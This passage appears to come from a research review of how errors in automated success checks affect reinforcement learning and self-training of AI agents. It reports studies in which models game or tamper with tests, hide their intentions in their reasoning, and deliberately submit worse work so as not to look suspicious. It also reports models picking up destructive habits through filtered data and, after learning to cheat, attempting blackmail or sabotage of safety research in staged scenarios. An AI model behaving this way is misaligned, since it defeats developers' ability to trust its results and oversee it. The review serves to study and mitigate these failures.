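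If a check's errors are random, running it again also helps. Requiring two passes multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR twice, which raises the share of true successes from 16% to 78% when the agent succeeds 1% of the time. This can work for tests that fail intermittently or a judge whose verdict varies. Rerunning doesn't help if the tests don't cover a case, and a different judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

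### From short problems to agents

Nearly all this evidence comes from short mathematics and programming problems. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found audits of the checks used for agents but no studies of how errors in those checks affect training.

The closest experiment is Zhu and Kang's, in which models wrote database queries and could run them, look at the results and revise them over several turns. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a public dataset, and found errors in the reference queries for 372 of them (62%). They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original data and once on a corrected version. Training on the original data gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set. Correcting for the error rate during training did not reliably help. People had made these mistakes in ordinary work, so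 the result is more relevant to agents than results from random flips, although a database question takes far fewer steps than a software repair.

The formula for the share of true successes applies to any task, but the tolerance for errors that Plesner and colleagues measured may not apply to agents. Their model started with nearly half of the available reward, while agents on hard tasks often start with a success rate of a few percent. The errors in their success check changed every time a problem came up, while a gap in a repair task's tests remains for every attempt. Agent training also tends to use fewer attempts, which leaves less time to recover from a slow start.

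On the other hand, an agent's false success may do less harm than a wrong answer in mathematics, because most of the agent's steps may still be sound. In Slinko and colleagues' distillation experiment, a weaker model learned a great deal even from failed repairs, although an agent has less to learn from its own failed repairs.

Longer tasks require a much stricter check. The agent in the earlier example, which gets each step right 95% of the time, completes 7.7% of 50-step tasks and 0.59% of 100-step tasks. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, 61% of the trajectories kept from the 50-step tasks would be true successes, but only 10% of those from the 100-step tasks. To raise that 10% to 90%, the check could pass no more than about one failure in 1,600.

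## When the agent learns to exploit the success check

Suppose an agent succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a hard task, and the check passes 95% of the successes and 5% of the failures. When the check's errors were random, three rounds of filtering brought this agent close to perfect. Now suppose the 5% of failures that pass are all of one recognizable kind, such as patches that hide an error message without fixing the bug, and that this kind always passes. The table compares the two cases, again assuming that each round makes the agent reproduce the mix of attempts the check kept.

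| Rounds completed | Random errors: true success | Random errors: pass rate | One kind always passes: true success | One kind always passes: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.9% | 1% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 16.1% | 19.5% | 16.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 75.6% | 15.4% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 93.7% | 14.8% | 99.3% |

The success rates match after one round because the check let through the same number of failures in both cases. In the second round, a failure that passed by luck has to be lucky again, and only one in 20 is. A patch that hides the error message passes every time, so, as in the earlier example of recurring errors, the filter has nothing left to remove. It even does slight harm, because it still rejects one true success in 20 and never rejects the bad patches, so the odds of success fall by 5% a round. (Youden's index was 0.9 on the first batch of attempts and is −0.05 on the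 second.)

Real agents can do worse than this, because they can raise their success rate only by changing how they work. Suppose honest work succeeds 30% of the time and the agent takes the shortcut in 5% of its attempts. The shortcut always passes the check, while honest work passes 28.5% of the time. If training changes only how often the agent uses each approach, the shortcut's share of attempts grows to 16%, 39%, 69% and 89% over four rounds. The pass rate rises from 32% to 92%, while true success falls from 28.5% to 3.3%.

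Researchers call this reward hacking. A developer who sees only the pass rate would think that training was going well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the rest of the training record doesn't help either, if its only information about correctness is the check's own results. If the patches that hide the error message were in fact good repairs, every prompt, attempt, test result and weight update would be the same, so no program that reads only those could tell the two situations apart.

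### Delay, plateau or collapse

The outcome depends on the exploit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They added known errors to the check and used the altered version to train two models for 500 steps, with a variant of GRPO and four attempts per problem. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each model solved in one attempt.

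| Error added to the check | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, at temperature 1.0 | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
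| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did some damage, especially to OLMo, but the results in the last three rows are much worse. When the check accepted near misses, the models soon produced almost only answers that passed. By about step 50, nearly every attempt in a group had the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau.

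The two keywords had very different effects because the model solved problems differently after using each one. After opening with "Certainly", it did the sum much as before, but when it mentioned Python, it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Rewarding mentions of Python destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic, which Egashira and colleagues call a collapse.

To measure this difference, they used what they call conditional advantage. Each attempt gets an advantage A\*(y), its score relative to its group under the perfect check. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is the average over the set S of attempts that contain it:

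C(t) = (1/|S|) Σ A\*(y), summed over y in S.

If C(t) is positive, attempts with the trigger are better than average. Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase that the check always passed. These are four of the phrases.

| Phrase that always passes | Attempts containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True success at the end |
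|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases correlated with good work spread and led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. Phrases correlated with bad work caused a collapse if they were common and had almost no effect if they were rare. The likely reason is that an exploit has to spread before the model becomes good at the task. While the model gets 20% of sums right, a phrase that always passes the check greatly raises its pass rate. Once the model gets 90% right, the phrase adds little, and one that was rare at the start may not have had time to spread.

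Reliability matters for the same reason, since an exploit becomes entrenched when it passes more reliably than the agent's honest work does. When "python" passed only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error and training was almost normal. In the opening example, if the bad patches passed only half the time, each round would favor true successes over them by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and the success rate would rise to 28%, 42% and 58%.

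This makes the average error rate a poor guide to how much harm a faulty check will do. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-miss answers that wrongly passed by accepting only those on one side of the right answer. The models ended up worse, apparently because the check now pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. Extreme false negatives did much less harm. When the check rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic.

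The same broad pattern appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But a model learns an exploit only if it already produces it sometimes. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that depended on that word had no effect on it. The experiments also used short arithmetic problems, and the researchers added the errors to the success check themselves. An agent that can edit files and run programs has many more ways to pass a check, and nobody knows in advance how often it will try each one.

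### Exploits that models have found

Coding agents have found such gaps without anyone planting them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Baker and colleagues in which a reasoning model could edit both a program and its tests. The model learned to alter the grading instead of the program, and under further training pressure it kept doing so but hid its intention in its written reasoning. The paper also cites ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task, so any pass is a sign of cheating. Leading models cheated on up to 76% of the realistic variants.

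Some models look for the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that a training version of OpenAI's o3 added irrelevant code to its answer because a grading file in its environment checked for that code. The paper also cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

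An agent may try an exploit, fail, and return to it later. Gupta and Joshi summarize a study by Wu and Tang in which models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. The models' early tries failed, and they went back to solving the problems legitimately for a while. Later tries succeeded, most readily when legitimate solutions earned little reward. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating on 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

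Model judges have failed in cruder ways. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs came to consist only of the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues used a fine-tuned judge that looked accurate on a fixed set of answers, but its scores diverged from true correctness at around step 450 of training.

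An agent can exploit even a bug-free check if the check measures only part of what the developer wants. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. One weakened check tested only whether the cited features were sufficient. The model learned to cite unnecessary features, in one case listing eight when three were enough, and the check didn't detect this. Of four such gaps in the check, three caused problems and one was harmless.

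### Exploits inherited from training data

An agent can also learn an exploit from the trajectories it imitates. Khalifa and colleagues studied this with a task based on the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the model must combine several numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files. An attempt counts as a success if the test passes. A separate program, which is not used in training, checks whether the arithmetic is right.

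OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 attempts, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2% of those, or roughly 190, o4-mini had failed to find a solution and had tampered with the files instead, without being asked to. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on all 15,599 attempts and then trained them with reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems.

Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six. Immediately after fine-tuning, these models almost never cheated, so testing them then would have revealed little cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to cheat on 80% to 90% of attempts, and their honest success collapsed. The other four cheated on fewer than 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did. The risk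 depends heavily on the model, for reasons that remain unclear.

The fine-tuning affected how the models cheated as well as how often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach.

Smaller models cheated sooner when a larger share of their training examples showed cheating. Khalifa and colleagues trained three such models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating. At 5%, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19% and its coding version at about 40%. At 10% and 20%, both reached 45% to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at all three shares, but took longer at 5%. Rajan's audit of public repair trajectories, described earlier, found wrong fixes in a few percent of the kept trajectories, which is close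 to the lowest share tested here. Most of those were probably honest mistakes, though, and scattered mistakes don't teach a model one repeatable trick.

After this training, models also cheated more on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, showed them a few of the tests, and used a monitoring model to identify passing solutions that had simply been fitted to those tests. The monitor flagged 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions before the training and 38% after it. The models had no test file to tamper with on HumanEval, so they seem to have learned to cheat in general rather than just one trick. The exact percentages are uncertain because the monitor's judgments agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

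### What a passing result does not screen out

Training data can make an agent more likely to cheat even when the check makes no errors and every kept trajectory is a real success. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 post, demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems in which one of the tests shown to the model was wrong. A prompt encouraged the model to pass all the tests, even by writing code for the special case, and the model wrote such code 28% of the time. The researchers used a model judge and their own inspection to discard those answers, then fine-tuned the model on the honest ones.

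Training with the encouraging prompt left in the data made the model cheat less than before, as one would expect. Training with the prompt removed made it cheat more than before on new problems of the same kind. The reasoning in the honest answers may explain why. It mentioned the tests in half of the answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. With the prompt gone, the model learned to bring up these considerations unasked and sometimes acted on them.

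The training set had only 146 examples, all from one kind of task, and the researchers didn't try training on the code without the reasoning, which would have tested more directly whether the reasoning was the cause. The same data also reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, though training with the prompt left in reduced it more. Still, it is common to remove part of a prompt before training, as Zelikman and colleagues did with their hints in 2022.

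Traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a model instructed to love cats writes sequences of random numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers, and a second copy of the model is fine-tuned on them. That copy then names the cat as its favorite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it mainly when both models had the same starting point, as they always do in self-training.

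In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the same effect in agents. They gave one copy of Llama-3.1-8B a habit of deleting things by training it on 150 tasks where deletion was right. That copy then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as recording a test result. They threw out every plan that mentioned deleting, removing or anything similar, and trained a fresh copy on the rest. They then gave the fresh copy ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

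| Model | Chose a destructive action first | Episodes that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Trained on plans from a model taught reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Trained on plans from the model that liked deleting | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The last column comes from a different test, in which the agent could investigate first and its actions took effect. A success check would have passed the training plans, since both the tasks and the methods were harmless. A second model reviewed the plans for any hint of deletion and removed one of 1,200, but the agent still learned the habit. The agent mostly followed explicit instructions not to destroy anything.

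These results vary a lot, with three training runs of the same procedure giving destructive-first rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The effect may also not be general. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. The effect was strongest when that addition was of medium size, vanished when they trained all the weights, and mostly vanished when the prompt in use differed from the prompt in training. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their result may not carry over to full fine-tuning. In self-training, the agent already has any such habit, and the risk is that filtering leaves it in place and a developer who trusts the filter won't look for it.

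Passing the check also doesn't show why the agent did the right thing. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model was trying to do what its developers wanted or what it thought the grader would reward. Both aims lead to the same behavior when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

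They used versions of o3 from partway through a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

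The promise result comes from one staged scenario, and the trend was weaker on some of the other tasks. The early version also broke its promise less often after either set of documents than it had before, so the documents did more than change its belief about the grader. Still, an agent that follows the grader this closely will do well in training when the check is accurate and start exploiting it when it isn't.

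### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

An agent that learns to exploit a test may also behave differently in situations unrelated to tests. In a November 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable checks. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and try to sabotage safety research.

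Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so correct programs failed, and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also behaved worse in staged scenarios, such as ones where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such change, and training on a version of the tasks without the loopholes lowered misalignment.

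This setup was extreme because cheating was the only way to pass. An agent that exploits a weak test on 2% of its tasks may not change in the same way. But the effect also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny cite earlier studies in which models became misaligned after fine-tuning on demonstrations of cheating, and a kept set full of attempts that exploited the test amounts to a collection of such demonstrations.

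### Remedies and the errors they were tested on

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defense against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no remedy shown to work against random, fixed and exploitable errors together. The table lists the main remedies and the errors researchers tested them on.

| Remedy | Error | Result | Limit |
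|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing unit tests | Tests that a model had passed with wrong code | Rajan's method repaired 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60 | No agent trained on the repaired tests |
| Closing gaps in agent tasks | Exploits of tool-use checks | Exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of task success | Mostly a test of finished models |
| Training a judge on known tricks | Trivial answers that fooled the judge | Prevented all eight collapses on two datasets | A new search found tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time |
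| Removing false successes before fine-tuning | The 1.2% of cheating examples in Countdown-Code | Cheating stayed near zero | Needs an accurate check of every kept example |
| Penalizing tampering | Cheating by a model already fine-tuned on those examples | Cheating fell below 20% | Needs a way to detect tampering |
| Using an accurate check on some training steps | Egashira and colleagues' keywords and near misses | Turned plateaus into delays | Preventing a collapse took every second step |

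Test repair can be targeted at the suites most likely to pass wrong code. Gupta and Joshi describe how Zhang used 16 sample programs per task to predict which suites those were. Repairing the 18 worst removed about half of the expected false positives. These leaky tests had barely affected training, so the experiment shows that the method finds gaps but not that it stops an agent from exploiting them.

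Removing the cheating examples gave the highest true success rate in Khalifa and colleagues' comparison, about 78% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the same reinforcement learning with the same weak check. This is encouraging for filtered fine-tuning, because the kept trajectories are a fixed set that a developer can inspect before each round, whereas in reinforcement learning new attempts arrive at every step. However, Countdown-Code has an exact test for false successes that takes almost no effort to run, and software repair has no such test.

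The penalty takes less work to apply when the exploit leaves traces. In Countdown-Code, cheating always alters a file, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect it. Larger penalties worked better, and the benefit carried over to HumanEval, where the rate of cheating fell from 38% to 15%. However, a penalty can only be applied to exploits that someone has anticipated.

Mixing in an accurate check did not remove the exploit in most of Egashira and colleagues' runs. The models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so they passed both checks. Using the accurate check on one step in ten was enough for them to learn this when the trigger was harmless, but not when it was "python". If a developer trains with a trusted check in this way, the agent may learn to exploit it too, so the developer needs a different check to measure true success.

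Other remedies change what the reward measures. Wu and Tang found an internal pattern in Phi-4-mini that accompanied cheating and reduced the reward for attempts that showed it. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) added a learned reward for resembling demonstrations. When 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, this method nearly matched training on the true reward on Countdown-Code and led to very little cheating. The method depends on the demonstrations being mostly good, and the paper warns that it won't always work.

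Changing the training prompt takes the least work. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, then removes that instruction afterwards. The model still learns to cheat, but in Jose and Stastny's experiments it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, using other models, found no measurable benefit. In Khalifa and colleagues' comparison, inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, but somewhat reduced honest performance. Forbidding the model to touch the tests was worse, and the stricter wording reduced true success to zero.

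Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same idea in advance by training it on 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model endorsed the idea when asked and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents.

A related method reverses the prompts from the "perfect labels" experiment. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* collects attempts under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and trains on them as if the prompt had allowed it. This prevented models from learning four kinds of misbehavior, including writing special cases for wrong tests and overwriting the evaluation. The method suits filtered fine-tuning because the developer already has the attempts and only has to change the prompts stored with them. But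 encouraging misbehavior during sampling and dropping the encouragement for training strongly induces misbehavior, according to the researchers' post, *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming*.

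## What the loop cannot add by itself

Even a perfect success check can only select from the attempts the agent produces. If every attempt at a task fails, filtered fine-tuning has no successful examples to train on, and GRPO has no differences in reward to use. The task then adds nothing to training, even if it is exactly what the agent needs to learn.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts on average.

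| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 256 | 22.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,995 | 95.0% |

At $1 per attempt, a 95% chance of a single kept trajectory costs about $3,000.

In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero no matter how long training lasts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so its success rate is never exactly zero. The practical limit is therefore how many attempts the developer can run. The equations also treat each task separately, but training on one task can raise the success rate on another. Several ways to overcome a near-zero success rate depend on this effect.

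### Getting a first success

Easier versions of a task are usually the best place to start, because an agent that can't complete a whole task can often complete parts of it. Suppose a 100-step task is made up of ten stretches of ten steps, and the agent gets through each stretch half the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). If the developer can turn each stretch into a separate task, half of the attempts succeed and training can begin. The table shows how the success rate on the long task changes as the agent improves on the short ones.

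| Success on ten steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

For most of this time, the model seems unable to learn the long task, and then it improves quickly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar pattern for reinforcement learning on tasks of mixed length. The model masters the short tasks first, gets almost no reward on tasks of the next length for a long time, and then learns them quickly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the same plateau and jump on synthetic programming problems, including kinds that the original model had never solved despite many attempts.

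If a task doesn't split naturally in two, the developer can start the agent partway through, for example with the faulty file open and the bug already reproduced.

Partial credit can give failed attempts different scores, which GRPO can then compare. For example, an attempt that fixes six of ten failing tests might earn 0.6 instead of zero. But the score has to measure progress on the hard part of the task. The repair tasks that Pan and colleagues built have 761 tests on average, and only about ten fail at the start, so an agent that changes nothing passes 98.7% of them. Even a score based only on the ten failing tests could teach the agent to fix the six easy ones and ignore the other four.

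Hints raise the success rate by revealing part of the solution. If the developer names the faulty file and then removes the hint before training, the agent learns to open the right file for no visible reason, but it can't know which file to open for a new bug. Singh and colleagues had a similar problem in mathematics, where showing the model the answer produced many solutions with wrong reasoning. Advice on how to search, such as reproducing the bug first, should be safer, because the agent still has to find the file and the trajectory records how.

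Demonstrations from a stronger model can supply a method that the agent almost never produces. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) needed very few of them in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in three rounds. In each round, they let the model make up to 256 attempts at each mathematics problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and ran GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty.

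Before training, the five models failed all 256 attempts on a combined total of 538 test problems. After training, they solved 226 of these at least once, but no longer solved about 38 that they had solved before. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points after GRPO alone.

The exact counts are uncertain because those for the Qwen models don't match the pass@256 scores in the same paper. The main comparison also can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of choosing problems by difficulty. The method wasn't always better, since Qwen3-8B solved 46.2% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt after ordinary GRPO and 34.4% after the full procedure.

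Transfer from related tasks takes the least extra work but is hard to predict. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 200 questions that it answered with a search tool. They also tested it on 100 mathematics problems before and after training, with 64 attempts at each. It solved 84 problems both times, gaining three and losing three.

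Short versions of the task are probably the best choice for a developer with no stronger model, because the agent's successes on them are real and the same kind of success check still applies. If a stronger model is available, a few demonstrations from it may help more than thousands of further attempts by the agent.

### New abilities or better reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. If it only improves reliability, the original model's abilities limit what the loop can achieve. Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@k before and after training, with k in the hundreds or thousands.

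*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well above the original at every number of attempts.

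Training can raise a model's average success on one attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average success on one attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the model now solves one problem instead of two.

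In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found a similar crossover when they tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME competition problems before and after GRPO (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*).

| Attempts | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

The best-known opposing evidence came from ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. To keep the model exploring, ProRL penalized it for moving away from a reference model and periodically reset that reference. ProRL argued that the ceiling appears mainly in fields the original model had already learned well, and that long training can extend reasoning in others.

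Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the original could solve. Losses also outnumbered gains for every other model they tested this way. But on three kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead of the original up to the largest number of attempts. On a hard graph-coloring task, both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, but training raised success on one attempt from 12% to 96%, a very large gain for anyone who can make only one attempt.

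The evidence for agents is more favorable. Zhai and colleagues gave their search agent 100 questions that took two dependent searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved five questions that the untrained agent could not, and failed one that the untrained agent had solved. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a new ability. A copy trained to imitate expert trajectories on the same training questions gained three and lost seven. The direct comparison between the two trained agents is stronger evidence, with nine questions that only the reinforcement-trained agent solved and one that only the imitator solved. But the imitator learned from trajectories that the researchers had constructed, so its losses are weak evidence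 about filtered fine-tuning on an agent's own successes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that agents trained with GRPO stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts grew. They used four benchmarks, including programming, database queries and a game of crossing a frozen lake. The advantage shrank when they limited the agents to a few turns, and on some tasks it reversed.

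The reason seems to be that the trained agents had become better at recovering from mistakes. Given the same situation, the trained agent chose a better next step than the original in only 46.8% of the programming cases and 42.8% of the lake cases. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, these shares rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the trained agent finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original.

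### What pass@k can and cannot show

A comparison at large k can show that training has made a solution harder to find, or that the original model could already reach it, but not that a solution is impossible for either model. If a model fails 256 independent attempts at a problem, its success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. Some problems will therefore move between "solved" and "unsolved" if the researchers sample again.

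Lucky guesses also raise scores when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would be right about once in 1,000 attempts. By the table at the start of this section, it would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and nearly all of them in 8,192. Wu and colleagues used 8,192 attempts for one of their comparisons, in which the original model reached 93.3% on AIME 2024 and the first version of ProRL reached 83.3%. Real models don't guess uniformly, but the original models usually give more varied answers than the trained ones, so luck is more likely to help them.

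Guessing can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the AIME problems that each model rarely solved. They found valid reasoning for five of the original model's six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and for four of the trained model's six. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

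On long tasks, ability and reliability become harder to tell apart. In the 100-step example above, the agent can complete each ten-step stretch half the time but almost never completes the whole task. Once it completes each stretch 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. One could describe this change as better reliability at ten familiar stretches or as the ability to do a new task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that training on solvable sub-tasks can build reasoning that the original model lacked.

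Zhu and colleagues found some support for this account in command-line tasks. Most of the trained agent's individual actions were fairly plausible under the original model, but complete successful trajectories were far less probable under it than under the trained agent.

Training on short mathematics problems seems mostly to make an agent more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, though it loses some others. When tasks have many steps, the same gain in reliability can let the agent complete ones that it would almost never have completed before training. Nearly all of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Filtered fine-tuning uses the same successes but ignores the failures, so there is little reason to expect it to extend an agent's abilities further than reinforcement learning does.

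### How variety shrinks

Filtering doesn't necessarily remove rare solutions. If two approaches to a task always work and the agent uses one four times as often as the other, the kept trajectories will have the same ratio on average. But a small sample can miss the rarer approach, and then the agent has no example of it to learn from.

Let D be the chance that two successful attempts at a task use different approaches. If the developer keeps m trajectories chosen at random and the agent then reproduces their mix, D falls on average to

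D × (1 − 1/m).

If two trajectories are kept per task, D halves in every round and 3% of it is left after five rounds, compared with 59% if ten are kept. A low cap on trajectories per task stops easy tasks from dominating the data, but it also makes D shrink faster.

Real agents should lose variety more slowly than this, because they learn from all their tasks together. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with a perfect check and a cap of two, the developer kept 1,355 trajectories, so a general habit that appears in 2% of them still has about 27 examples. An unusual idea that only one task needs has far fewer, so it can still be lost quickly.

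GRPO can eliminate rare solutions even without random variation in sampling. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the correct approach that was most common at the start eventually replaces all the others. Training reinforces it more often because it appears in more attempts, even if a rarer approach works equally well.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's responses were much less varied after GRPO. Across 16 responses to the same problem, the original model used an average of 15.6 different openings, and the trained model used 3.2. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem". This opening itself helped, since forcing the original model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from training.

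Losses can also grow as training continues. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of reinforcement learning. On a set of olympiad problems, its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. After 30 steps it had gained 13 problems and lost 22, and by the end it had gained 5 and lost 61. On two other problem sets, it gained more than it lost at some points during training but finished below its starting score.

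More randomness in word choice doesn't necessarily make answers more varied. In ProRL, the model's word choices became less predictable while its final answers became more alike.

Simple remedies have helped little or not at all. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the original model still overtook the trained one. Sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature also gave a small improvement. A penalty for moving away from the original model left success on one attempt about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

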